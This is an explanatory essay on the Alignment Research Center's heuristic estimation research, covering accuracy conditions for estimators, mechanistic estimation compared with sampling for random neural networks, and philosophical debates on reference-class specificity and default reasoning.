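The merge of the row and column estimates is also not accurate with respect to the matrix-sum estimate, although each of the two is on its own. Adding the matrix-sum estimate and a constant to the regression corrects this. For 2 × 2 matrices, the result is

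row + column − matrix sum + 1/2.

This has the same form as the digit-sum merge 90.5 + 94.5 − 90, apart from the constant. It gives 10.5 for the example and lowers the mean squared error from 2/3 to 1/2.

### Negative estimates

A matrix with no negative entries cannot have a negative permanent, but the three-way merge can give a negative estimate because it subtracts the matrix-sum estimate. For example, the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (0, 0) has permanent 0. Its row and column estimates are both 0 and its matrix-sum estimate is 2, so the merged estimate is 0 + 0 − 2 + 1/2 = −1.5.

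The Alignment Research Center does not consider a negative estimate a fault in itself, since the estimator has not yet been given an argument pointing out that the entries are non-negative. Once it has, it should be able to correct the mistake. It is easy to prove that a sum of non-negative products is non-negative, so respect for proofs requires that there be an argument that keeps G's estimate at zero or above for every non-negative matrix, whatever other arguments G receives.

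The obvious correction is to replace negative estimates of such matrices with zero. Each corrected estimate is closer to the truth, so the mean squared error falls. But the correction only raises estimates, so their average, which was right before, is now too high and the estimator is no longer 1-accurate. We could run the regression again to restore accuracy, but this would change all the estimates and might make some negative again.

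Christiano and colleagues suggest that an artificial estimator might meet every requirement. It would return the same constant for all non-negative matrices and a weighted sum of the three estimates, with suitably adjusted weights, for all others. They reject it because it would ignore all three estimates for exactly the matrices that the new argument is about. The permanent example therefore does not prove that the requirements conflict. The objection is that the known ways of meeting them together are unreasonable, which is partly a matter of judgement.

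### Multiplying instead of adding

For non-negative matrices, there is a simple merge that is never negative:

row × column ÷ matrix sum.

In the example, the matrix-sum estimate of 12.5 does not account for the rule that the entries must come from different rows and different columns. Accounting for the rows alone lowers it to 10.5, a factor of 0.84, and accounting for the columns alone lowers it to 12, a factor of 0.96. The merge applies both factors to 12.5, as if the two corrections were independent. This gives 10.5 · 12/12.5 = 10.08, very close to the true value of 10.

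When every entry is 0 or 1, Christiano and colleagues can justify this more formally. Suppose we draw n positions in the matrix at random, allowing repeats. The matrix-sum estimate is proportional to the probability that all n entries are 1. The row estimate is proportional to the probability that they are all 1 and come from different rows, and the column estimate is the same for columns. The permanent is proportional to the probability that they are all 1 and come from different rows and different columns. If we presume that having different rows is independent of having different columns among draws in which every entry is 1, we get the formula above. This is an instance of Tao's advanced heuristic, where the obvious connection is that both events require the entries to be 1.

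But the merge is not 1-accurate over the sixteen 2 × 2 matrices whose entries are 0 or 1, although the row estimate is. The permanents of these matrices average 0.5, while the merged estimates average about 0.41 (taking the estimate for the all-zero matrix as 0, since the formula gives 0/0). Yet the merge has a mean squared error of about 0.034, compared with 0.0625 for the row estimate, so a test of accuracy would favour the estimate with the larger error.

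Regression on all three estimates, with weights fitted to these sixteen matrices, does better than either, with a mean squared error of about 0.015. The multiplicative merge has the advantage of not needing a distribution.

Christiano and colleagues also tried replacing the matrix-sum estimate with one that draws n different positions. This brings the merge closer to self-accuracy but does not achieve it. For the sixteen matrices, the change raises the average estimate to about 0.47, again counting 0/0 as 0.

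When the entries are normally distributed, the original merge is not well defined, because the entries can add up to zero while the row and column estimates do not. When the sum of the entries is close to zero, the estimate can be very large.

This merge conflicts with accuracy because it corrects by ratios, while accuracy depends on whether adding a multiple of some predictor would improve an estimate. On a logarithmic scale, the merge adds the row and column estimates and subtracts the matrix-sum estimate. Regression does the same on the ordinary scale for 2 × 2 matrices, apart from the constant. But an error that averages zero on one scale generally doesn't average zero on the other.

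### Why ARC rejected accuracy

Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality. They cited the results on the hafnian and the permanent, and the seemingly arbitrary choice of distribution. They still believed that a good heuristic estimator, if one exists, should satisfy some formal version of the principle of unpredictable errors, but they had no version they were satisfied with.

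The hafnian case study supports this conclusion by showing that exact regression, one method of combining estimates, can be infeasible even for two simple estimates. It would be stronger evidence against accuracy itself if someone proved the conjectures about other kinds of merge or showed that approximate merges are also infeasible. The permanent case study raises a more basic objection, which would remain even with unlimited computing power. An estimator that uses the fact that a quantity is non-negative can get closer to the truth but become less accurate in ARC's sense.

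Nobody appears to have proved or refuted either conjecture since. The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods for estimating quantities such as the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s, and compares them with random sampling. The methods roughly match or outperform sampling on most of the problems the paper covers, but they are further behind on permanents. They take no arguments as input, because a random matrix has no special structure for an argument to describe, so they do not address how an estimator should merge the arguments it receives.

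## By what standard are heuristic estimators judged now?

ARC now judges its estimators mainly by how accurate they are for a given amount of computation, and compares them with random sampling. The change began at the end of the 2024 paper, where Christiano and colleagues proposed building probabilistic models of a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. In one simple model, the activations in each layer are jointly normal. We calculate approximate means and covariances for each layer from those of the layer before, and the mean at the last layer estimates the network's average output.

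Such models avoid having an estimator estimate its own output, but we still need a way to tell good ones from bad ones. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center describes the test it adopted. A good method should be at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs and averaging the results, given the same computing time.

Sampling is a demanding benchmark because it works on any network. The average of N samples has an expected squared error equal to the variance of a single output divided by N. Sampling works poorly for rare events, which are ARC's main practical concern. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only if three independent things go wrong, each with probability one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and we would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate it directly. Someone who knows about the three conditions can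 estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply the results.

### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that "mechanistic" methods can always do at least as well as sampling. ARC's earlier papers used the word "heuristic" instead of "mechanistic", which has no formal definition. Roughly, a method is mechanistic if it never relies on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

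The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates this with the numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If we check 100 numbers and 60 score +1 while 40 score −1, sampling gives an estimate of 20/100, or 0.2. A mechanistic method that presumes the other scores are unrelated and average zero gives 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. G treated the selected terms in π⁺ the same way. If the scores did lean towards +1, ARC would expect there to be an argument that explains why, and the estimator should change its answer only once it has that argument.

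In the principle's average-case form, M(c, x) is the output of a computation, where c selects an instance, such as the weights of a network, and x is a random input. For every architecture M, there should be a mechanistic estimator G that meets two conditions for every tolerance ε > 0.

- Its running time is at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run M on 1/ε² inputs.
- Its error satisfies E_c[(G(c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].

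The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error of sampling with 1/ε² inputs. E_c is an average over random instances, so G may do badly on some of them.

A trained network is not a random instance, so ARC's main version of the principle adds arbitrary parameters θ and an explanation π of their structure. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π whose length is at most a constant multiple of θ's, such that G(θ, π, c, ε) meets the same two conditions for every ε. The principle keeps c random because π could otherwise just contain the answer, rather than help with many questions about θ that have not been chosen yet.

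The explanation π should describe structure and leave the rest to calculation. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple heuristic argument suggests 50%. Perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and by chance the circuit outputs 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. Then π only has to state that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and G can check the combinations itself. If G has time to check only 512, it should assume that half of the rest give 1. If we treat each combination's output as a coin flip, the expected squared error of G's estimate is 512 · 0.25/1,024², or about 0.00012, compared with 0.25/512, or about 0.00049, for 512 random samples. This is better than sampling, but not dramatically, which is why the general principle requires only that G match sampling.

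### The average output of a random network

ARC's most detailed result concerns the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple function to each result, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) draw the weights at random and give them to an algorithm that estimates the network's average output over standard normal inputs.

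We can calculate the averages exactly in the first layer. Suppose a neuron computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ from two independent inputs. The sum is normal with a standard deviation of 5, so its average after ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.3. The second layer is harder because its inputs are correlated and no longer normal.

Wu and colleagues describe these distributions by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The higher cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K.

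1. It starts with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. At each matrix multiplication, it calculates the new cumulants from the old ones by an exact rule.
3. At each activation function, it uses a polynomial approximation to estimate the new cumulants and drops most of those above order K.
4. At the last layer, it returns the estimated means.

The difficult part is deciding which terms to drop. In a network with n neurons per layer, the covariance of two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, so its higher powers soon become negligible. The variance of a single neuron does not shrink as n grows, so Wu and colleagues separately handle terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. This adjustment and a related one make the mean squared error fall in proportion to 1/n^K for wide networks, whereas without them it does not fall with width.

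For a network of width n, sampling needs 1/ε² runs of about n² steps each to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their basic algorithm also takes time of order n²/ε². Storing the cumulants more compactly lowers this to n/ε² when ε² is at most of order 1/n², which is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proofs require polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers.

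In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the compact versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10–100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, most of which goes to minor operations in the current code.

The algorithm also did well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate the probability that an output neuron's value exceeds a threshold in networks with four hidden layers, with about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1/5,695. The algorithm's relative error was still below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that.

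### Random products

The 2026 work on random products applies the same approach to quantities of the form

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · … · F(cₖ, x),

where c₁ to cₖ are random and we want the average over x. One example is the probability that a random direction x lies within 90 degrees of each of k given directions. Presuming independence gives 1/2ᵏ. For two given directions 60 degrees apart, this is 1/4, but the true probability is 1/3 because they overlap more than independent conditions would. Other choices of F give the number of solutions of a random logical formula and the permanent of a random matrix.

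The Alignment Research Center (ARC) multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, because the exact product would become too complicated. For the problem with directions, the simplified version is the polynomial of limited degree with the smallest mean squared error over x. In general, the method keeps whatever is most likely to affect the final average. We can work this out because we know the distribution of the remaining factors. The problems ARC has solved this way are highly symmetric.

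### The estimation challenge

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, opened a public contest to estimate the average output of random MLPs. Entrants may use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

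So far, sampling has done better. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, though AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries when Phase 2 opened. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of width 256, far deeper than those on which ARC's algorithm had beaten sampling. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of width 1,024, to help methods based on cumulants. A win for those methods would therefore be weak evidence about their performance on deep, narrow networks. Phase 2 accepts entries until 17 October 2026.

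*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is a participant's survey of the published methods, made with the help of a language model. It describes a mechanistic entry that had 77% less error than ARC's algorithm with K = 3. The entry's error was still about eight times that of a refined form of sampling that uses carefully spaced inputs. The same team reduced the error of a sampling estimate by about 18% by correcting it with a mechanistic model of the first nine layers. These figures come from participants' own reports, not from the final evaluation. They suggest that a mechanistic model can add useful information even when it is less accurate than sampling on its own.

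### Does matching sampling make errors unpredictable?

An estimator can perform as well as sampling and still make predictable errors. For example, an estimator that always returned the right answer plus a fixed amount equal to sampling's typical error would meet the standard without being 1-accurate.

Sampling is not self-accurate. Suppose the true averages for a family of networks have mean 0 and variance 1, and sampling adds independent noise with variance 0.25. High estimates tend to be too high and low ones too low, and the average product of the estimate and its error (the true average minus the estimate) is −0.25. Multiplying every estimate by 0.8 would reduce the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.2.

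An estimator can also be accurate without matching sampling. The last-layer weights in Wu and colleagues' networks are as likely to be positive as negative, so the true answers average zero over all networks. An estimator that always returns 0 is therefore 1-accurate and self-accurate, but its error stays the same however much time we allow.

The two standards agree for the best possible estimator. If an estimator has the least mean squared error in some class, and the class also contains every estimator made by adding a multiple of X to it, then ARC's earlier proof about correcting an estimate shows that it must be X-accurate. The best estimator for a given amount of computing time would therefore have errors nearly uncorrelated with any predictor that takes little enough time to add. But the matching sampling principle only requires an estimator to be no worse than sampling.

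Some of the algorithms still use the older idea. In the problem with directions, each simplified polynomial minimizes squared error over x among polynomials of the permitted degree, so its error is uncorrelated with all of them. This is multiaccuracy over the inputs to one instance, and it does not guarantee that the final estimates are accurate over many instances. The principle also does not relate the estimate from one explanation to the estimate from a fuller one, as iterated estimation was meant to do.

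### Which instances should count?

Like accuracy, the principle needs a distribution, because it averages over random instances. ARC now has several reasons to accept this. One is that requiring accuracy on every instance would be too demanding. If c could be any program, G would have to estimate the average output of the worst-case program without any explanation, because π cannot depend on c.

The distribution is also less arbitrary for neural networks than for mathematical expressions, because training usually starts from random weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction, with its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* as part of the base case. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would be to update the estimator as training changes the weights.

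ARC also hopes that an explanation can turn an unusual network into a typical one. Suppose π is a much shorter program that quickly reconstructs the weights θ. If π cannot be shortened further, perhaps G can treat it as a random program and apply a method that works on average. ARC presents this only as a possible approach, and it depends on the unproven idea that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also allow a shorter description.

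These reasons do not help with a single quantity such as the number of twin primes below N. Such a quantity has no random c, so an explanation could simply state the answer.

### Finding the explanations

The main version of the principle claims that a good explanation exists, but not that anyone can find it. David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), raised the difficulty of finding explanations in a series of posts on obstacles to ARC's programme. ARC shared the series on its blog.

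ARC's answer in 2025 was a "train and explain" version of the principle. For every training algorithm T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that takes at most a constant multiple of T's running time. E receives the same random seed as T, so it can follow all of training and record structure as it forms. G must then match sampling on average over the seeds as well as over c. If E takes as long as T, training and explaining a network takes twice as long as training alone, which ARC would readily accept to avoid a catastrophe.

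One reason to follow training instead of studying the finished network is that the final weights might hide the network's structure. Most cryptographers believe that one can rewrite any program so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If the weights hid the structure this well, analysing them after training would be hopeless, but an algorithm that had tracked the structure as it formed could still describe it.

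G would have to accept some of these descriptions without proof. Suppose T tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. E can report the high average but has no short proof of it. ARC accepts that G need not verify such reports, because E is meant to help G. This avoids the problem of selected arguments by changing the task. In 2022 ARC wanted an estimator that misleading arguments could not push away from the right answer, whereas here G only has to work with an explainer designed for it.

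A researcher at ARC returned to these problems in 2026, speaking only for himself. He thinks Matolcsi's posts predate much of what is now central to the programme. He does not answer them point by point, but he concedes a good deal, including that ARC has no complete account of what kinds of structure exist, how to write them down or how an estimator should use them. His best guess is that explanations will be a form of compression. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, shows why this is not simple. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the whole network, but reconstructing it from them means repeating the training. A useful explanation might therefore be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last.

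The closest ARC had come to a trained network by the end of 2025 was an MLP with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer of weights. The explanation consists of the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them during training. Computing an estimate from the coefficients requires approximating an infinite sum, for which ARC had only a partial method. The 2026 post says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to find and use structure, and that continuing to fail at this "will be a huge red flag".

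## Do the two properties capture what specificity was for?

Unlike the matching sampling principle, iterated estimation and error orthogonality constrain how an estimate relates to a better-informed one, which is also what the rule of specificity is about. With a few further assumptions, an estimator that meets ARC's conditions will expect its estimate from more arguments to be at least as good as its estimate from fewer. This is much of the reason to prefer the more specific of two conflicting estimates. But the conditions don't require an estimator to use the arguments it receives, and they often don't determine what it should conclude from them.

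### Why more arguments should help

The following derivation is not ARC's. Let Π be a set of arguments that contains a smaller set Π′. Write g for the better-informed estimate G(Y | Π) and h for the less-informed estimate G(Y | Π′). The error of h is the error of g plus the difference between the two estimates:

Y − h = (Y − g) + (g − h).

Squaring both sides gives

(Y − h)² = (Y − g)² + 2(Y − g)g − 2(Y − g)h + (g − h)².

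Now let G estimate both sides from some set of arguments Π₂ that lies within Π. By linearity, we can estimate the four terms on the right separately. Error orthogonality, applied twice, makes the two middle terms zero. The product (Y − g)g is the case where X is Y and Π₁ is Π, and the product (Y − g)h is the case where X is Y and Π₁ is Π′. What remains is

G((Y − h)² | Π₂) = G((Y − g)² | Π₂) + G((g − h)² | Π₂).

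The last term is an estimate of a square. As long as it is not negative, G's estimate of the squared error of g is no larger than its estimate of the squared error of h. The equation has the same form as the Pythagorean identity for a Bayesian's errors. The digit sum fits this equation, since a proof of the first digit should lower the expected squared error from 165 to 156.75, and this reduction of 8.25 equals the expected squared revision.

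Two steps depend on G having certain arguments, as well as on the conditions. The first treats (Y − h)² as equal to its expansion. Christiano and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that linearity and respect for proofs justify this. If two expressions are provably equal, there is an argument that makes G's estimates of them agree, whatever other arguments G has. The second step requires that the estimate of a square not be negative, and respect for proofs also provides an argument that ensures this.

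Π₂ must contain both arguments, and so must Π, because Π₂ is part of Π. This is circular, because the expressions contain the program G(Y | Π), so the arguments in Π would have to be about expressions that mention Π. A general proof that the algebra holds for all numbers would avoid the circularity, but only if G can apply a general proof to a particular expression, which ARC's requirement does not guarantee.

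The same algebra gives the stronger result that G should estimate g alone to be at least as good as any weighted sum of g and h. The error of any such sum equals Y − g plus some other weighted sum of g and h, and error orthogonality again removes the cross terms. Similarly, in default reasoning, once we know that Tweety is a penguin, we drop the default about birds instead of averaging it with the default about penguins.

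Iterated estimation alone would not be enough. The estimator that moves its estimate of the digit sum twice as far as it should can satisfy this property, but its expected squared error after reading the first digit is still 165, the same as if it had ignored the proof. Moving three times as far as it should would raise the error to 189.75.

Suppose that 5% of birds are penguins, which never fly, and that 96% of other birds fly. Then 91.2% of all birds fly. Let Y be 1 if a randomly chosen bird flies and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who doesn't know what kind of bird it is should estimate Y at 0.912, with an expected squared error of 0.912 · 0.088, or about 0.0803. Someone who knows whether it is a penguin makes no error on penguins and has an expected squared error of 0.96 · 0.04 on other birds, which averages about 0.0365 over all birds. The 5% of birds that are penguins account for 95% of the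 improvement.

The improvement holds only in expectation. In this example, 3.8% of birds are flightless without being penguins. Learning that such a bird is not a penguin raises the estimate from 0.912 to 0.96, which is further from the truth.

Christiano and colleagues illustrated the same point with the sum A + B + C, where each term is either +1 or −1 and G estimates each at 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate of the sum from 0 to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and a valid argument has doubled the error from 1 to 2. If we treat B and C as coin flips, this happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise the sum is 1 or 3, and the proof reduces the error. Given A = 1, the expected squared error still falls from 3 to 2.

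### Exact frequencies

In *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, Thorn observed that advocates of preferring narrower reference classes, from John Venn in 1866 to Thorn himself, had taken little care to argue for the preference, probably because it seemed so plausible. He then argued for it on grounds of accuracy.

Suppose we sort a population into the finest groups we can distinguish and know exactly what share of each group has some property. A policy assigns each individual a probability of having the property. Thorn considers only policies that assign the same probability to all individuals in a group, which excludes an oracle that knows which individuals have the property. He proved that within each group, no such policy gets a better total score than using the group's frequency as the probability. The proof covers every proper scoring rule, including squared error.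 A measure of accuracy is a proper scoring rule if a person expects to do best on it by reporting her real probabilities.

This result is stronger than the derivation for G in one respect, because it concerns actual accuracy in the population. The derivation concerns only G's estimates of its own errors, which can be badly wrong.

Thorn also explained why the rule does not follow from Carnap's requirement of total evidence. Suppose a person learns that 60% of a broad class have some property, that 90% of a narrower class within it do, and that a certain individual belongs to the narrower class. Under Carnap's requirement, her new probability that the individual has the property should equal her earlier probability conditional on all this evidence, which need not be 90%.

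ARC's conditions have the same gap. A Bayesian with an unusual prior could answer 50% here without violating either law of conditional expectation, and an estimator could do the same without violating iterated estimation or error orthogonality. To get from the frequency to the estimate, we need a further principle that we should treat the individual as a typical member of the class.

### When the narrowest class has little data

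We rarely know frequencies exactly, and the narrower the class, the fewer members we are likely to have observed. ARC's conditions then count against the simple rule of always using the narrowest class.

For example, suppose a large class has many subclasses, and the share of members with some property differs between them. A subclass's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the average share is 1/2. We observe two random members of one subclass and want to estimate its share.

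If we use the observed rate, our estimate is 0, 1/2 or 1. Its error averages zero over the subclasses, so the estimate is 1-accurate. But high estimates tend to be too high and low ones too low. The average product of error and estimate is −1/12, so the observed rate is not self-accurate. Its expected squared error is 1/12, the same as if we had ignored the subclass and answered 1/2. Halving the distance between the observed rate and 1/2 gives estimates of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 and reduces the expected squared error to 1/24. These are the Bayesian estimates, and their errors are uncorrelated with anything we can compute from the two observations.

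The table gives the expected squared error for different numbers of observations.

| Members observed | Observed rate in the subclass | Always answering 1/2 | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/18 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/24 |
| 10 | 1/60 | 1/12 | 1/72 |

With one observation, using the observed rate is twice as bad as ignoring the subclass. With ten, it is almost as good as the Bayesian estimate. At every sample size, the best estimate combines the subclass with the broader class, giving the broader class less weight as observations accumulate.

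This is a problem for "the narrowest class wins" but not for "the better-informed estimate wins". The Bayesian estimate is better informed than either alternative, because it uses both the observations and the average over all subclasses. The two versions of the rule agree when we know the frequencies exactly, which may be why people seldom distinguish them.

Advocates of the rule knew about the problem. Reichenbach asked for the narrowest class with suitable statistics, and *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults* (2013) attributes a similar proviso to the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who required "adequate" statistics. It adds that probabilists disagree about what to do when the statistics are poor, and that some Bayesians combine data from several subclasses. Such a proviso needs a cutoff, below which we ignore the subclass completely and above which we ignore everything else. In the table,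 the Bayesian estimate beats both options in every row, so no cutoff would match it.

Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, give an example in which the poor statistics are a wide range. We know that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, but only that between 0% and 99% of magpies do. If Tweety is a magpie, specificity gives a probability between 0 and 0.99 that Tweety chirps, which is almost no information. Kyburg's "strength rule" instead keeps the more precise range for birds, because the range for magpies doesn't contradict it.

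Thorn's argument still holds in a modified form. He showed that when we don't know the frequencies, using the expected frequency in the narrowest class maximises expected accuracy. In the example with two observations, the expected frequency is the Bayesian estimate of 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. His modified rule therefore agrees with ARC's conditions, although we now combine the two classes when we calculate the expected frequency.

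### Narrow classes that mislead

A narrow class can also mislead when its statistics are excellent. In another example from Bacchus and colleagues, Eric has jaundice, and 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, so the natural estimate of the probability that Eric has hepatitis is 80%. But Eric also belongs to the class of jaundiced patients without hepatitis, plus Eric himself. This class is narrower, and almost nobody in it has hepatitis, so specificity would give Eric a probability near zero.

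Kyburg and Pollock responded by restricting which classes count, in ways that exclude classes built with "or". Bacchus and colleagues object that this also excludes useful information. Their example is Tay–Sachs disease, which they say occurs only among Jews of eastern European descent and French Canadians from a certain area. If we know only that 2% of babies in the two populations together have the disease, we need a class built with "or" to use that fact. Kyburg himself observed that the restrictions do not completely solve the problem.

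A ban on predictable errors handles Eric's case without restricting the form of a class. We could build the same kind of class around any jaundiced patient. Someone who trusted these classes would give every such patient a near-zero probability of hepatitis, but 80% of them have it, so her errors would average about 0.8. She would also violate the law of iterated expectations, because before she knew which patient she would be asked about, she could predict that her estimate would fall from 80% to almost zero once she considered that patient's special class. The Tay–Sachs class doesn't have this problem, because using its 2% for every baby in the two populations gives errors that average zero.

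This is perhaps the clearest case in which ARC's conditions improve on specificity. They exclude the misleading class because of its effect on the estimates, whereas Kyburg and Pollock had to find something wrong with how the class is defined. The average error is the more reliable of the two tests, since an estimator that put every jaundiced patient near zero from the start would not revise its estimates predictably and so would pass the other test.

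### Good's theorem

Good's theorem on the value of evidence extends the case for better-informed estimates from accuracy to decisions. Suppose a person must choose one of several actions, either now or after seeing the result of a free experiment. For each possible result, the action that then looks best has at least as high an expected utility as any action she could have fixed in advance. Averaging over the results, she expects to do at least as well by looking first, and strictly better if there is some chance that the result will change her choice to an action she then considers better.

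Others had the idea before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 article by Hosiasson.

Good's theorem becomes the inequality we derived for G when the action is to announce an estimate and the penalty is its squared error. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) treats the epistemic value of evidence separately from its pragmatic value. The distinction matters here because the average versions of ARC's conditions guarantee an improvement in squared error but not in every decision.

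For example, suppose a forecaster announces a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of rain equally often, and it rains on 30%, 30% and 90% of those days respectively. The forecaster's errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the forecasts, so the forecasts are both 1-accurate and self-accurate. Their mean squared error is 0.19, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every day. Suppose also that a ticket costs 25 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. Someone who follows the forecasts buys only on the 50% days, when she gains 5 cents on average, and the 80% days, when she gains 65 cents. Over all days, she gains about 23 cents a day. Someone who buys a ticket every day gains 25 cents a day on average.

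Calibrated forecasts would prevent this. So would requiring accuracy with respect to a further predictor, namely whether the forecast exceeds the price of the ticket.

Good's theorem also depends on how the person learns. The proof assumes that she becomes certain of some proposition and conditionalizes on it, as Graves (1989) explains in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*. Graves extends the result to uncertain evidence, using Richard Jeffrey's rule for revising beliefs. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem can fail for people with imprecise beliefs, under several plausible theories of how they should decide. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* argues that the theorem's conclusion is false without the proof's presuppositions.

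A heuristic estimator does not conditionalize, so Good's theorem does not automatically apply to it. Error orthogonality can replace the theorem for one kind of penalty, but it does not require the estimator to use evidence. In Good's argument, evidence is worth nothing to a person who would make the same choice whatever she learned. The same is true of an estimator that never revises. Its estimates g and h are always equal, so the expected squared revision is zero and the equation we derived holds with no improvement. Specificity is stronger because it does not allow a person to ignore the narrower class.

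### Specificity without probabilities

Logicians can state this stronger requirement without numbers. *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) treats defaults as hypotheses that we may assume whenever they are consistent with the facts. A theory is a set of assumed defaults, and it explains any conclusion that follows from it together with the facts. When two theories explain conflicting conclusions, Poole prefers the more specific theory.

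To compare theories, he separates facts that are necessary in a domain from facts that happen to be true. It is necessary that emus are birds, but not that Edna is an emu. He then asks which other facts would have been enough for each theory to apply. If we knew only that Edna was a bird, "birds fly" would still explain that she flies, but "emus don't fly" would explain nothing. No fact would make the emu theory apply without the bird theory, except one that settles the matter directly, such as that Edna does not fly. The emu theory is therefore strictly more specific.

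This comparison covers cases that ARC's conditions do not. In another of Poole's examples, university students are typically adults and adults typically have jobs, but university students typically don't. Poole's definition favours the default about students, even though "students are adults" is itself only a default. *Another perspective on Default Reasoning* likewise allows one description to be more specific than another by default. Iterated estimation does not relate an estimate based only on the argument that Fred is a student to one based only on the argument that Fred is an adult, because neither set of arguments contains the other.

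The same is true even when one fact implies the other. An argument that Edna is an emu does not contain the argument that she is a bird. To compare the two estimates, we have to put both arguments into the larger set. We then have to assume that adding "Edna is a bird" makes no difference to an estimator that already has "Edna is an emu". ARC's informal requirement about irrelevant arguments would justify this assumption, but the two conditions do not.

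Redundant links cause a similar problem in networks of classes. An early system, NETL, resolved conflicts by following the shortest path. The path from Edna to "emu" to "doesn't fly" has two steps, while the path from Edna to "emu" to "bird" to "flies" has three, so the system gets the right answer. But if someone adds a direct link from Edna to "bird", which adds no information, both conclusions are two steps away. David Touretzky's "inferential distance" avoids this because it depends only on whether there is a path from one class to the other. There is a path from "emu" to "bird", so "emu" is the more specific class no matter how many redundant links are added. Poole showed that his own definition gives a meaning to Touretzky's rule. Thorn lists the work of John Horty and colleagues (1990) among approaches to defeasible reasoning that include specificity, and considers specificity closely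 related to Reichenbach's rule.

Poole found that, under his definition, combining two conclusions, each from the more specific theory, can give a conclusion whose theory is no longer strictly more specific than its rival. *David Poole's Specificity Revised* (2013) identifies a more basic fault: the relation is not transitive. One theory can be more specific than a second, and the second more specific than a third, without the first being more specific than the third. The paper proposes a corrected relation. Ranking by expected squared error cannot have this fault, because numerical order is transitive.

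Numbers also help when every case is exceptional in some way. Bacchus and colleagues describe a puzzle, also from Poole, in which every species of bird is exceptional in at least one respect. If we conclude by default that Tweety is typical in each respect, we contradict this. Suppose there are twenty equally common species, each exceptional in one respect that it shares with no other. Then a random bird is typical in any given respect with probability 95%. By linearity, the expected number of respects in which it is exceptional is 20 · 0.05 = 1, which is correct because every bird is exceptional in exactly one. The contradiction arises only if we round each 95% up to certainty.

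But default reasoning is also about what a subclass should inherit. Penguins are unusual birds, but we still expect them to be warm-blooded. Bacchus and colleagues report that many systems have trouble with this, because once a class is exceptional in one respect, they stop it from inheriting anything. ARC's conditions do not require inheritance either. Suppose an estimator puts the probability that a random bird is warm-blooded at 95%. Its estimate could go to 0% if it learns that the bird is a penguin and to 100% if it learns that the bird isn't. If 5% of birds are penguins, these average to 95%, so the revision is not predictable. The estimator has no evidence for this exception, but neither condition rules it out as long as the estimates are consistent with each other.

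### Quakers and Republicans

The best-known hard case for specificity is Dick, who is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not. Neither class contains the other. Under Poole's definition, the theory that Dick is a pacifist and the theory that he is not are each more general than the other, so Poole prefers neither.

ARC's conditions do not determine the answer either. To show this, we can construct two populations of 1,000 people that differ only in how many members of each group are pacifists.

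| Group | People | Pacifists in the first population | Pacifists in the second population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quaker and Republican | 20 | 20 | 0 |
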